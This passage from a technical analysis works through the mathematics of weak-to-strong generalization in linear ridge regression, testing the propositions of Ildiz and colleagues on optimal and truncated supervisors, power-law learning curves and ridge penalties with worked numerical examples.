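| 200 | 0.39 | 3.76 | 1.95 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 300 | 0.22 | 4.16 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 4.73 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

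The supervisor's coefficients start out almost equal to the true ones and rise slightly above them. The gain peaks at 1.14 near direction 84, and the two curves cross at about direction 126. Beyond that, the true coefficients keep growing while the supervisor's fall towards zero, and the last one is 93% smaller than its true value. The supervisor amplifies about a quarter of the directions, but its main effect is to remove detail that cannot be learned from 200 examples.

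### When the truth is the best supervisor

If all the eigenvalues are equal, every direction has learnability n/p, so the average learnability, Ω, is also n/p. Every direction is then exactly at the threshold and has a gain of 1, so no supervisor can do better than the true labels.

When all directions have the same variance, larger labels don't help, even though the student shrinks every coefficient to n/p of its proper size (40% with 500 features and 200 examples). Whatever the labels, the student's coefficients lie in the space that the training examples span, and noise-free true labels lead it to the point in that space closest to b. Because the excess risk is proportional to the squared distance from b, this point also has the lowest risk. No other labels could do better, even if someone chose them after seeing the training inputs. Label noise does not change the conclusion, since it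 adds the same amount to the risk of every supervisor's student.

This link no longer holds when the variances are unequal. The student still finds the point closest to b in ordinary distance, but its risk weights errors along strong directions more heavily. In the earlier case of one example with features 3 and 1 and true coefficients (1, 1), the label is 4 and the student learns (1.2, 0.4). If the two features have variances 9 and 1, the excess risk is 9 × 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.72. With a label of 3.41, the student would have learned (1.02, 0.34), and the risk would have been 0.44. A supervisor in the two-stage model cannot tune each label like this, because its coefficients are fixed before the inputs are drawn. But it can still help on average, because of the same mismatch between ordinary distance and risk.

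Ildiz and colleagues state in Corollary 1 that the best supervisor equals the truth only if the covariance is isotropic. Strictly, this requires the true coefficients to be nonzero in every direction. If they were nonzero only in directions whose learnability equals Ω, no supervisor could improve on the truth, even with an uneven spectrum. An exact match is unlikely, but the true coefficients could more plausibly be concentrated in directions with learnability close to Ω, which would leave little to gain.

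True labels are also best when the student has more examples than features and no penalty. Without noise, ordinary least squares would then recover the supervisor's coefficients exactly. There is no shrinkage to compensate for, and the labels contain nothing that the student cannot learn. The student's excess risk is

Σᵢ λᵢ(b_s,ᵢ − bᵢ)² + σ²p/(n − p)

The supervisor affects only the first term, which is its own error. That error is zero when b_s = b, so any departure from b adds to the student's error. This is Proposition 2 of Ildiz and colleagues. The change at n = p is gradual, because the learnabilities, Ω and the best gains all approach 1 as n rises towards p.

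### Whether the student also beats its supervisor

The optimal supervisor is inaccurate by design, but it can still predict better than its student. In the running example, the supervisor's excess risk is 0.19² × 1 + 0.63² × 0.5 = 0.236, less than half of the student's 0.510.

The formulas also show when the student does beat its supervisor. Per unit of signal energy, the supervisor's error along direction i is (gᵢ − 1)², and the student's risk is 1 − sᵢgᵢ. The student's is lower when gᵢ > 2 − sᵢ. Substituting the best gain reduces this to a short condition:

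sᵢ > 2Ω

For the student, a direction's learnability must therefore be at least 2Ω, twice the amplification threshold. Since no learnability exceeds 1, this is possible only if Ω is below one half, so no direction meets the requirement in the example with 500 features. In the running example 2Ω is 0.88, so the strong directions, with a learnability of 0.8, fall slightly short.

A spectrum with more weak directions can meet the condition. With 100 noise-free examples, 40 directions of variance 9 and 800 of variance 1, the effective penalty is 9, the learnabilities are 0.5 and 0.1, and Ω is 0.18. If all the signal energy, again set to 1, lies in the 40 strong directions, the best supervisor multiplies their coefficients by 1.64. Its own excess risk is 0.64² = 0.41, but a student trained on its labels has a risk of 0.18, compared with 0.30 for one trained on true labels. Here the improvement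 does come from compensation, because the supervisor has no weak signal to remove. The supervisor predicts poorly because it exaggerates the strong coefficients, and the student's shrinkage undoes most of that exaggeration.

### Shifting the inputs instead of the labels

A student can also benefit when its training and test inputs come from different distributions. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derive the error of kernel regression under such a mismatch and find that the mismatch sometimes lowers the error. Their procedure for finding a good training distribution for a fixed test distribution resembles the search for a good supervisor.

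Ildiz and colleagues go further and present the two problems as equivalent, arguing that multiplying a coefficient by a gain has the same effect as multiplying the feature by it. Both changes produce the same label, but the student learns different coefficients because it fits that label to different inputs. In the example with features 3 and 1 and true coefficients (1, 1), doubling the second feature changes the label to 5, and a student trained on the input (3, 2) learns (1.15, 0.77). Doubling the second coefficient instead also gives a label of 5, but the student now sees the input (3, 1) and learns (1.5, 0.5). Proposition 1 does not depend on the equivalence, so the best gains are still correct, but they apply to reshaping labels, not to choosing which inputs to train on.

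## Supervisors that leave out weak directions

The best supervisor rescales each true coefficient by its own factor. A cruder supervisor, which can only copy a coefficient or set it to zero, should zero those that the best supervisor would shrink by more than half. In the running example, these are all 300 weak coefficients. The student's risk is 0.643 with true labels, 0.571 with the cruder supervisor, and 0.510 with the best one, so the cruder supervisor achieves a little over half of the possible improvement.

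### The rule for dropping a direction

With only two possible gains, the supervisor can simply compare them. At a gain of 0, direction i adds its full signal energy to the student's risk and causes no scatter. At a gain of 1, it adds (1 − sᵢ)²/(1 − Ω) times its signal energy. The supervisor should therefore drop the direction when

(1 − sᵢ)² > 1 − Ω

This is Proposition 3 of Ildiz and colleagues. The supervisor should drop a direction when learning it adds more to the student's error than ignoring it. In the running example, 1 − Ω is 0.56. The supervisor drops a weak direction because its (1 − sᵢ)² is 0.64, which is above 0.56, and keeps a strong one because its value is 0.04.

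The proof uses the fact that each direction contributes to the risk separately. So in the running example, 350 comparisons are enough to find the best of the 2³⁵⁰ (more than 10¹⁰⁵) possible keep-or-drop supervisors.

Along each direction, the risk is a parabola in the gain, symmetric about its minimum at the best gain. Whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer to the best gain therefore gives the lower risk, so the supervisor drops a direction when its best gain is below one half and keeps it when its best gain is above one half. In the running example, the gain in the weak direction changes from 0.37 to 0, which raises the student's risk by 0.037, and the gain in the strong direction changes from 1.19 to 1, which raises it by 0.025.

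As with the best gains, the size of the true coefficient doesn't affect whether a direction should be dropped. Suppose the weak directions had a signal energy of 5 instead of 0.5, so that they held most of what there is to predict. The student would predict badly either way, but its risk would be 5.07 with the weak directions dropped, compared with 5.79 with true labels. Constructing the truncated supervisor also requires less knowledge than constructing the best one. It requires the spectrum, to decide where to cut, and the true coefficients for the directions that are kept, but not for those that are dropped.

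Truncation helps only by reducing scatter. Dropping a direction always increases its distortion, from (1 − sᵢ)² to 1 per unit of signal energy. In the running example, the total distortion rises from 0.360 to 0.540, while the scatter falls from 0.283 to 0.031. This supervisor never enlarges a coefficient, so its benefit cannot come from correcting the student's shrinkage. Li and Cai's main analysis leaves out the scatter, so it would rank the truncated supervisor below the truth.

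### Where the cut falls

Solving the rule for the learnability shows that the supervisor keeps a direction when

sᵢ > 1 − √(1 − Ω)

The right-hand side equals Ω/(1 + √(1 − Ω)), which always lies between Ω/2 and Ω. The best supervisor switches from amplification to shrinkage at Ω, so the cut comes further down the spectrum than the switch. Just below the switch, the best gain is slightly less than 1, so a supervisor that can only keep or remove a coefficient does better to keep it.

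In the example with 500 features and 200 training examples, the best supervisor amplifies the first 126 directions, and the truncated one keeps the first 203. The truncated supervisor therefore leaves 77 directions unchanged that the best supervisor would shrink. Near the cutoff, it hardly matters whether a direction is kept (a gain of 1) or removed (a gain of 0), because the best gain is almost halfway between the two. At direction 200, for example, it is 0.52. In the far tail the best gain is close to zero, so removing those coefficients hardly hurts the student compared with using the best labels.

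Proposition 3 also states that the truncated supervisor's student outperforms the true-label student. This holds only if at least one direction with a nonzero true coefficient falls below the cut, which an uneven spectrum does not guarantee. If the strong directions in the running example had variance 3 instead of 16, the learnabilities would be 0.5 and 0.25, Ω would be 0.31 and the cut would be at 0.17. Both learnabilities would be above the cut, so the best keep-or-drop supervisor would keep all the true coefficients. A supervisor free to choose any gains could still do better by multiplying the strong coefficients by 1.38 and the weak ones by 0.79.

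The original running example is also fairly close to the boundary, since its weak directions have a learnability of 0.20 and the cut is at 0.25. With 126 examples instead of 100, the student would learn enough of the weak directions for the supervisor to keep them.

### What is weak about this supervisor

Ildiz and colleagues call this supervisor weak because it uses fewer features than its student, 50 instead of 350 in the running example. But its coefficients for those 50 features are exact, which they describe as the case of a supervisor trained on unlimited data.

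Omitting a relevant feature biases the remaining coefficients only if that feature is correlated with the ones that remain, because their coefficients then take over part of its effect. Features along different eigen-directions are uncorrelated, so with enough data the omitted signal averages out like any other noise, and the model can still learn the remaining coefficients exactly. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) makes the same point about simulations that leave out 25 important predictors.

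This argument limits the kinds of weak model to which the result applies. Rotating the axes to the eigen-directions is harmless for the student, but for a supervisor with fewer features, it matters which ones are missing. Each eigen-direction is usually a mixture of many measured features, so a supervisor that lacks some of them does not simply leave out the weak eigen-directions. Its remaining coefficients also pick up part of the missing signal, so they differ from the true ones.

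A small model also need not cut off weak directions sharply. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a supervisor limited only by its number of neurons, m. Its input weights are random and fixed, and its output weights fit the truth as well as possible. On average it keeps a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + ν) of each true coefficient, where ν is the number that makes these fractions add up to m. The student's learnability follows the same formula, with the number of examples in place of the number of neurons.

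In the running example, a supervisor limited to 50 random mixtures of the features would, by the formula, keep on average 56% of each strong coefficient and 7% of each weak one. The truncated supervisor also uses 50 features, but it keeps the strong coefficients in full and drops the weak ones. Limited width suppresses the weak directions most, as it should in theory, but it also shrinks the strong coefficients, which the best supervisor would enlarge.

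The truncated supervisor's student cannot outperform it. With the truncated labels, the student's risk is

R = Σ_dropped λᵢbᵢ² + [σ²Ω + Σ_kept λᵢ(1 − sᵢ)²bᵢ²]/(1 − Ω)

The first sum is the supervisor's own error, and the rest cannot be negative, so the student's error is at least as large as the supervisor's. In the running example, the supervisor's error is 0.5 and the student's is 0.571. (Coincidentally, the weak directions alone also contribute 0.571 to the true-label student's risk.) Ildiz and colleagues present Proposition 3 as a mechanism for weak-to-strong generalization, but it shows only that the student can beat one trained on true labels.

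### Cutting the student instead of the labels

In the running example, removing the weak directions from the student and keeping the true labels makes the student much worse, even if those directions do more harm than good. The table gives the student's excess risk for each combination.

| Student's features | True labels | Truncated supervisor's labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 350 | 0.643 | 0.571 |
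| The 50 strong ones | 1.01 | 0.50 |

The two figures for the restricted student follow from an exact formula in Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*. When least squares uses p features and n examples, with p at most n − 2, the expected squared error is

(omitted signal energy + σ²) × (1 + p/(n − p − 1))

The proof assumes features of equal variance, but the formula also holds here because rescaling the features does not change least-squares predictions when p is smaller than n. With true labels the omitted signal energy is 0.5, and the formula gives 0.5 × (1 + 50/49) = 1.01. About half of this is the omitted signal itself. The other half is error in the student's 50 coefficients. The labels still contain the weak signal, but the student has no weak features, so that signal acts as noise of variance 0.5, which the student fits with its strong features.

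The truncated supervisor's labels contain no weak signal, so they depend only on the 50 features that the restricted student has. With 100 noise-free examples, the student recovers the 50 coefficients exactly and has the same error as its supervisor, 0.5. This is lower than the 0.571 of the full student, whose 300 unnecessary features still shrink and scatter its strong coefficients. However, the restricted student is more sensitive to label noise, and its error is higher than the full student's when the noise variance exceeds about 0.3.

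Whether to restrict the student depends on the true signal, whereas whether to truncate the labels does not. With true labels, the restricted student does better than the full one only if the weak directions' signal energy is below about 0.08, roughly a sixth of its actual value. Belkin and colleagues show a similar dependence when they compare two ways of choosing a student's features. If the choice favours features with the largest true coefficients, the best student uses no more features than examples, but if the choice is random and the noise is low enough, the best student uses every feature.

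*On the number of variables to use in principal component regression* (Xu and Hsu, 2019) analyses a student that learns from true labels using only the highest-variance directions, a method called principal component regression. The analysis assumes noise-free labels, variances that follow a power law and true coefficients drawn at random with no preferred direction. When the numbers of features and examples are large, a student with all the features has lower risk than any student restricted to fewer than n features. The example with 500 features shows the same pattern, although its true coefficients are not random. The best restricted student keeps a little over 90 directions and has a risk of 0.22, while the student with all 500 has a risk of 0.12. Yet on the same spectrum, a supervisor should drop nearly 300 of the 500 directions from the labels.

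Xu and Hsu point out that a student that chooses directions by variance alone may be unlucky and keep the ones least related to the label. A supervisor that truncates labels does not face this problem, because variance alone determines which coefficients it should drop.

Removing weak directions from the student is less harmful when data are plentiful. In Oliveira and Paquette's setting, the student has unlimited examples labelled by its supervisor and stops training early, before its coefficients along weak directions have moved far from zero. The omitted signal does not disturb the other coefficients, because unlimited data leave no chance correlations between directions. In addition, much of what the student leaves out is the supervisor's error, which it would reproduce in full if it trained to the end.

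### Supervisors that see more than their students

In ordinary distillation, the supervisor is the larger model. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) study a supervisor that uses every feature and a student that uses only some of them. They prove that the student's coefficients approach the same values whether it trains on true labels or on the supervisor's predictions, but that they scatter less around those values when it trains on the predictions, which contain no label noise. Some scatter remains because the predictions also depend on features the student lacks.

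The restricted student in the running example has only this second kind of scatter. Its true labels are noise-free, so they are identical to the predictions of a perfect supervisor with all 350 features. Training on them leaves the student with a risk of 1.01. A supervisor that uses only the student's 50 features predicts less accurately but halves that risk. A small student with limited data can therefore do better with a supervisor that lacks the same features than with a perfect one.

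Xie and colleagues also analyse spectral truncation in a different problem, approximating a known matrix by a much simpler one of rank 1. Their supervisor keeps only the matrix's few largest eigenvalues. Under certain conditions this speeds up the student's training, but it does not change the solution the student reaches. The student works from the whole matrix rather than a sample, so the part the supervisor removes could not act as noise.

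## How large the gain is and whether it grows with data

When the variances and signal energies both follow power laws and features far outnumber examples, the best supervisor lowers the student's risk by nearly the same proportion regardless of the number of examples. For variances of 1/i², the reduction is 38% if the signal energies fall as i^(−1.5), and at most 50% for any target. The best supervisor therefore lowers the student's learning curve (its risk as a function of the number of examples) without changing the curve's exponent.

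### Where the two cut-offs fall

Suppose direction i has variance λᵢ = i^(−α) and signal energy λᵢbᵢ² = i^(−β), with α and β both above 1. A larger α makes the spectrum steeper, and a larger β puts more of the signal into the leading directions. Suppose also that the number of directions is unlimited, which approximates a student with far more features than examples. The learnability then becomes

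sᵢ = 1/(1 + (i/K)^α)

where K = τ^(−1/α) is the position in the spectrum at which the student learns exactly half of a coefficient. The learnabilities still have to add up to n. For large n their sum is close to an integral, which equals Kπ/(α sin(π/α)), so

K ≈ n × α sin(π/α)/π

The half-learned position therefore moves out in proportion to the sample size, and τ = K^(−α) falls as n^(−α). Integration by parts shows that the squared learnabilities add up to (α − 1)/α times as much as the learnabilities themselves, which gives

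Ω ≈ (α − 1)/α

Ildiz and colleagues prove both limits in their Proposition 4, with errors of order 1/n. Overfitting then inflates the error by a factor of 1/(1 − Ω), which equals α.

Putting these values into the earlier rules for amplifying and dropping a direction gives two cut-offs, both proportional to n (Proposition 5). The best supervisor amplifies the directions up to C₁n, and the best keep-or-drop supervisor keeps those up to C₂n, where

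C₁ = α sin(π/α)/(π(α − 1)^(1/α))

C₂ = α sin(π/α)/(π(√α − 1)^(1/α))

| α | Ω | Amplify up to | Keep up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.66n | 1.12n |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.64n | 0.99n |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.66n | 0.92n |
| 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.70n | 0.90n |

The cut-offs depend little on how steep the spectrum is. A keep-or-drop supervisor should use roughly as many directions as the student has examples, so halving the number of examples halves the number of directions it should use.

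Ildiz and colleagues counted the directions that pass the keep-or-drop rule with 500 features, for α = 1.5, 3 and 4.5. They found that C₂n predicts the count well, most accurately for the steeper spectra. The formula is less accurate for flatter spectra because it includes variance beyond the 500th direction, which a model with 500 features lacks, and flatter spectra have more of that variance. In the earlier example with 500 features and 200 examples, the formula gave a keep-or-drop cut-off of 198, and the exact cut-off was 203.

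### The size of the gain

For α = 2 and noise-free labels, the risk has a simple closed form. Write u for i/K. Per unit of signal energy, direction i adds 2u⁴/(1 + u²)² to the risk with true labels and u⁴/(1 + u⁴) with the best ones. Weighting both expressions by u^(−β) and integrating over all directions gives the fraction of the true-label risk that remains:

cos(π(β − 1)/4)/(3 − β)

This holds for β between 1 and 5, and the value at β = 3 is π/4. The table also gives the corresponding results for the keep-or-drop supervisor. The last column shows by what factor the number of true-labelled examples would have to increase to lower the risk as much as the best supervisor does.

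| β | Risk left by the best supervisor | Risk left by truncation | Share of the best supervisor's gain from amplified directions | Equivalent increase in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 62% | 64% | 2% | 2.6 times |
| 2 | 71% | 76% | 9% | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 79% | 91% | 50% | 1.13 times |
| 4 | 71% | 98% | 91% | 1.12 times |
| 6 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 1.19 times |

The first row has the same exponents as the main example of Ildiz and colleagues. In that row, truncation achieves about 94% of the possible improvement, compared with a little over half in the running example. This is because 84% of the true-label student's risk comes from directions beyond the truncation cut-off, where the best gains are below one half. Amplifying the strong directions adds almost nothing to the improvement.

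As β rises, amplification becomes the main source of the gain. For β above 2α + 1, which is 5 here, nearly all the risk comes from the first few directions. The student learns these almost completely, but the small part it misses still contributes more risk than the whole tail. The best supervisor corrects the tiny shrinkage in these directions, which reduces the risk to a fraction Ω of its original value. Truncation doesn't change these directions, so it leaves the risk almost unchanged.

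This halving is small in absolute terms. With 200 examples and β = 6, the best gain in the first direction is about 1.00006, and the true-label student's risk is about 0.00000001, for a signal whose total energy is about 1. Label noise with a variance of one millionth would add about 80 times that risk to each student's risk. The gains for rough targets, with β near 1, are more robust because the risk is larger.

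Image datasets give some evidence about which rows matter in practice. In *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, Simon and colleagues estimated both exponents for standard image datasets, using kernels derived from convolutional networks. They found that α and β were similar and that the learning curves fitted a power law without any label noise. If α and β were both 2, the best supervisor would lower the risk by 29%, as much as 41% more data would. This is only an illustration, since the spectra of the image datasets need not fall as 1/i².

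### Why more data does not widen the gap

With true labels and no noise, the risk falls as n^(−(β − 1)) when β is below 2α + 1, the same rate as the signal energy beyond roughly the first n directions. When β is above 2α + 1, the risk falls as n^(−2α), the same rate as τ², because the remaining error comes mostly from the slight shrinkage of the leading coefficients. According to Proposition 6 of Ildiz and colleagues, the best supervisor leaves both exponents unchanged. So does the best keep-or-drop supervisor, because its student's risk lies between that of the student trained on true labels and that of the best supervisor's student.

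For β below 2α + 1, the proof uses the directions between the two cut-offs. The best supervisor shrinks the coefficients in these directions by less than half, so they still cause scatter in the student. The scatter from this band alone is of order n^(−(β − 1)), so the total risk cannot fall faster than that.

A shorter argument uses the earlier formula for the fraction of each direction's risk that remains after reshaping. That fraction is never below the smaller of Ω and 1 − Ω. Since Ω converges to (α − 1)/α, the best supervisor can reduce the noise-free risk by at most a constant factor, which is 2 when α = 2. The bound applies to each direction separately, so it holds for any true coefficients, whether or not they follow a power law. Reshaped labels could improve the exponent only if the spectrum made Ω approach 0 or 1 as the sample size grew.

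The absolute gain shrinks with more data. For α = 2 and β = 1.5, the best supervisor lowers the risk from 0.417 to 0.257 with 100 examples, and from 0.042 to 0.026 with 10,000. The risk falls by about 38% in both cases, but the absolute reduction is ten times smaller with 10,000 examples.

With fixed label noise, even the proportional gain shrinks as n grows. For α = 2, noise of variance σ² adds about σ² to both students' risks, however large n is. If σ² were 0.1 in this example, the best supervisor would lower the risk by 31% with 100 examples but by only 11% with 10,000. Ildiz and colleagues avoid this by assuming, as Simon and colleagues do, that the noise variance falls at least as fast as the noise-free risk. Without this assumption, the noise would eventually far exceed the part of the signal that remains to be learned, and both learning curves would flatten.

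### Learning curves with a finite number of features

A real student has a fixed number of features p, so the power-law results apply only while the number of training examples n is much smaller than p. Ildiz and colleagues show this by plotting the risks on logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. They use α = 2, β = 1.5 and between 50 and 450 training examples. With 500 features, the curves are roughly straight at first but bend as n approaches p. The curves stay much closer to straight lines with 5,000 features.

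The risk formula shows what happens to the gain over the same range.

| Examples | Risk left by the best supervisor, 500 features | Risk left by the best supervisor, 5,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65% | 63% |
| 450 | 89% | 65% |

For a student of fixed size, the proportional gain shrinks as the amount of data grows. With 500 features, it falls from 35% to 11%. The gain must disappear by n = p, where the true labels become the best supervisor.

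In the plot with 5,000 features, the two curves are nearly parallel, but both are steeper than predicted. Between 50 and 450 examples, the risk formula gives average slopes of about −0.60 for true labels and −0.59 for the best labels, whereas the limiting slope is −0.50. Using 5,000 features is not enough to reach that limit, because signal energies of i^(−1.5) fall so slowly that the omitted directions beyond the 5,000th still matter.

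A further simulation uses supervisors that are themselves fitted by regression. It has 1,000 features, equal numbers of examples in the two stages (from 50 to 900), true coefficients all equal to 1, and four spectra with α between 0.5 and 2. The measured risks again follow nearly straight lines while n is small compared with p, and the lines bend as n approaches p. This supports the risk formula for the two-stage process, but it doesn't test Proposition 6, which concerns the best possible supervisor. The proposition also assumes that α is above 1, which excludes two of the four spectra (α = 0.5 and α = 1).

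### How much of this has a rigorous proof

Proposition 6 describes the risk formula in the limit of infinitely many features. In that limit, power-law eigenvalues violate the conditions of Theorem 1, so the result is exact for the formula, but applying it to real students requires extrapolation.

Cheng and Montanari's theorem allows eigenvalues that fall to zero, but it requires the true coefficients to have a finite sum of bᵢ²/λᵢ. With the power laws used here, each term is i^(2α − β), so the sum is finite only if β is above 2α + 1. The theorem therefore does not cover the rougher targets, including the main example. Cheng and Montanari think the restriction is an artefact of their proof and expect the approximation to hold without it.

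Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, prove an approximation for the risk of a student that learns from another model's labels, also without a lower limit on the eigenvalues. The approximation requires a positive ridge penalty. Its error bound is absolute, so it can exceed the risk when the risk is small, but they conjecture that the error is proportional to the risk.

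### Students that improve on their teacher's exponent

Wu and colleagues also find that a student can have a better exponent than its teacher, which seems to contradict Proposition 6. Their teacher learns from n noisy true labels by ridge regression on random features, and the student learns from the teacher's noise-free predictions. If the teacher's ridge penalty is far too small, the teacher fits so much noise that its risk doesn't fall as n grows. A student with a larger effective penalty fits fewer directions and excludes most of that noise. With enough teacher-labelled examples and features, the student's risk can fall as n^(−(β − 1)/β), which for β up to 2α + 1 is the fastest rate that any method can guarantee with fixed label noise. A student can also improve on the exponent of a teacher that has too few random features, even if the teacher's own labels were clean, provided that the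 student is wider and β is above α + 1.

Wu and colleagues compare the student with its teacher, which may be badly tuned, while Ildiz and colleagues compare it with the same student trained on true labels. When Wu and colleagues tune the teacher optimally, no student improves on its exponent, and their simulations with 20,000 feature directions show the same. In Wu and colleagues' setting, the teacher's predictions carry no fresh noise, so the student can filter out the errors that noise caused in the teacher, whereas the comparison in Proposition 6 gives both sets of labels equal noise. A student can therefore improve on a poor teacher's slow learning curve, but neither paper finds a supervisor whose labels give a better exponent than true labels used well.

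## Explicit ridge penalties, and whether tuning the student would do as well

A ridge penalty is easier to tune than a supervisor because it can be chosen with some held-out labelled data, without knowing the true coefficients. Whether it can replace a reshaped supervisor depends on which directions carry the signal. In the running example, the best penalty on true labels lowers the student's risk from 0.643 to 0.642, while the best supervisor lowers it to 0.510. If the weak directions carried no signal, a negative penalty on true labels would do slightly better than the best supervisor.

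### The formulas with a penalty

For a student with a ridge penalty μ, the effective penalty τ solves

n = Σᵢ sᵢ + nμ/τ

where sᵢ is still λᵢ/(λᵢ + τ). (Ildiz and colleagues scale the penalty by p instead of n, so their equation has pμ/τ.) The penalty takes nμ/τ units out of the learnability budget. With μ = 1 in the running example, τ rises from 4 to 5.6 and the learnabilities add up to 82 instead of 100.

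The risk formula, the best gain and the rule for dropping a direction keep the same form, with Ω = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ². Ildiz and colleagues prove an error bound for this student that holds for a range of penalties at once, so it also covers a student whose penalty depends on the data.

The paper adds that Propositions 1 and 3 and Corollary 1 carry over to an explicit ridge penalty if only τ is changed. This is true of the two propositions but not of all of the corollary, which also writes Ω as Σsᵢ²/Σsᵢ. That ratio equals Ω only when the learnabilities sum to n. With a positive penalty they sum to less than n, and Ω is smaller than the ratio. In the running example with μ = 1, Ω is 0.34 and the ratio is 0.42. Using the ratio would therefore set the amplification threshold too high.

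The corollary's last claim, that the truth is the best supervisor when the covariance is isotropic, also fails. With 500 features of variance 1, 200 examples and μ = 1, every direction has learnability 0.26 and Ω is 0.17. Every direction is therefore above the threshold, and the best supervisor multiplies all the coefficients by 1.45. Without label noise, this lowers the student's risk from 66% of the signal energy to 62%. Training on true labels with no penalty would lower it further, to 60%.

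Proposition 2, which says that true labels are best when there are more examples than features, also assumes a student without a penalty. With 100 features of variance 1, 200 examples and μ = 1, the best gain is 1.94, and it lowers the noise-free risk from 35% of the signal energy to 15%. The penalty again causes the problem, since an unpenalised student would recover the coefficients exactly. But if the label noise has half the variance of the signal, the unpenalised student's risk is 50% of the signal energy. The best penalty on true labels gives 28%, and the amplifying supervisor, with μ still at 1, gives 20%.

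Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) give a second proof of the risk formula, under different conditions, in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*. They study regression shift, in which the coefficients behind the training labels differ from those behind the test labels, as they do for a student trained on a supervisor's labels. Setting the training coefficients to b_s and the test coefficients to b in their Proposition 1 gives the formula used here, for any ratio of features to examples and for some negative penalties. The features can be mixtures of independent components with slightly more than four finite moments, so they need not be Gaussian, and b_s can have any shape, including one fitted to the spectrum. The eigenvalues must be bounded away from zero, and the result holds in the limit as n and p grow together, with no error bound for a given size.

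### Large labels under a heavy penalty

In the isotropic examples, amplification beats the best penalty only because the label noise in the model is the same for every supervisor. A supervisor that doubles its coefficients therefore doubles the signal in the labels without changing the noise.

This freedom is worth most when the penalty is heavy. The student's coefficients are then close to

wᵢ ≈ (1/(nμ)) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼᵢ

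which is the average product of the label and the feature, divided by μ. The division shrinks signal and noise alike. The supervisor can undo it for the signal by enlarging its coefficients in proportion to μ, while the noise stays divided. For an isotropic covariance, the best gain approaches τ/(1 + p/n), and the risk, as a fraction of the signal energy, approaches

(p/n)/(1 + p/n)

The limit does not depend on the noise variance. With twice as many features as examples, it is 67%. A student that learns from true labels with the best penalty has a risk of 78% if the noise variance equals the signal energy, and 96% if it is ten times as large. The supervised student can reach 67% in both cases.

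No real supervisor could do this indefinitely. The model assumes that label noise has a fixed size, however large the labels are. In practice, labels often have a limited range, as probabilities do, or errors that grow with the quantity they describe. If the noise grew in proportion to the signal, multiplying all labels by a constant would only multiply the student's coefficients by the same constant. For an isotropic covariance, this rescaling cannot beat a well-chosen penalty, as the work on spectral filters below implies.

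The convention is harmless for a student without a penalty, because no supervisor can lower that student's noise term and the ratio p/n limits the best gain. With a penalty, that limit no longer holds, because Ω can be arbitrarily close to zero.

### Tuning the penalty on true labels

The natural objection is that the central result compares the best supervisor with an untuned student. The table shows the running example with penalties of zero and above.

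| Labels and penalty | Risk without noise | Risk with noise variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, no penalty | 0.643 | 1.036 |
| True labels, best penalty | 0.642 | 0.850 |
| Best supervisor, no penalty | 0.510 | 0.903 |
| Best supervisor, best penalty | 0.510 | 0.701 |

Without noise, tuning the student's penalty hardly changes the risk, even at the best value of about 0.18, because the same penalty applies to both groups of directions, whereas the supervisor can treat them separately. A larger penalty reduces the scatter that the weak directions cause, but it also shrinks the strong coefficients, which are already too small.

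When the noise variance exceeds about 0.4, the order reverses, and a student trained on true labels with the best penalty has lower risk than an unpenalised student trained with the best supervisor. The comparison in the central result is therefore fair to true labels only when they contain little noise, because anyone training on noisy labels would use a penalty.

The last row shows that a supervisor can still help a well-tuned student, but part of that gain comes from larger labels. The best supervisor in that row raises the variance of the signal in the labels from 1.5 to about 3.0. If that variance were held at 1.5, the lowest possible risk would be about 0.74, so a little under a third of the improvement over 0.850 comes from making the signal larger relative to the noise. The rest comes from giving the strong directions a larger share of the label.

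People usually choose the ridge penalty by trying several values on held-out data. *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (Timmermans and Alvarez, 2026) instead calculates it iteratively, starting from rough estimates of the coefficients and the noise. When there are more features than examples, the method needs two preliminary regressions, and on synthetic data it came close to the best possible prediction. However, it minimises the error on the training inputs. If the labels have no noise, the penalty that minimises this error is zero, whereas the best penalty for predictions on new inputs can be positive or negative.

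### Negative penalties

A student with few examples already behaves as if it had a penalty, so the best explicit penalty may be a negative one that offsets part of it. With a negative penalty, the usual minimisation has no solution when p exceeds n, because coefficients outside the space spanned by the training examples could grow without limit. Patil and colleagues therefore define the student by the algebraic formula for ridge regression, which keeps the coefficients inside that space. The formula works until the penalty is negative enough to cancel the smallest sample variance within that space.

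Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, found that with noise-free labels and more features than examples, the best penalty is negative if the true coefficients tend to be larger along directions of higher variance, and positive if they tend to be smaller. Label noise raises the best penalty. Patil and colleagues extend the result for negative penalties to signals that follow this pattern less strictly, such as one split equally between the directions of highest and lowest variance.

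The running example is just inside the range where the best penalty is positive. Its average squared coefficient is 1/(50 × 16) = 0.00125 along a strong direction and 0.5/300 = 0.00167 along a weak one. If the weak directions had a signal energy of 0.375 instead of 0.5, the two averages would be equal and the best penalty would be zero. With a signal energy below 0.375, the best penalty would be negative.

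Suppose the weak directions had no signal at all. With true labels and no penalty, the student's risk would be 0.0714, and the best supervisor would lower it to 0.0468. A penalty of −0.87 on true labels gives 0.0453. Both methods counteract the shrinkage of the strong coefficients, and here the penalty does it slightly better without anyone having to know b. (Earlier work often allowed penalties only down to a cruder limit, here −0.76, which would have excluded the best value. The exact limit that Patil and colleagues use is about −1.00.)

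Reshaped labels and penalties can also work against each other. In one illustration by Patil and colleagues, the test coefficients are twice the training ones, which corresponds to a supervisor that halves every true coefficient. The best penalty is then negative because it has to undo the supervisor's error. Without that error, it would never be negative in this regime, where the student has twice as many examples as features.

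### A separate penalty for each direction

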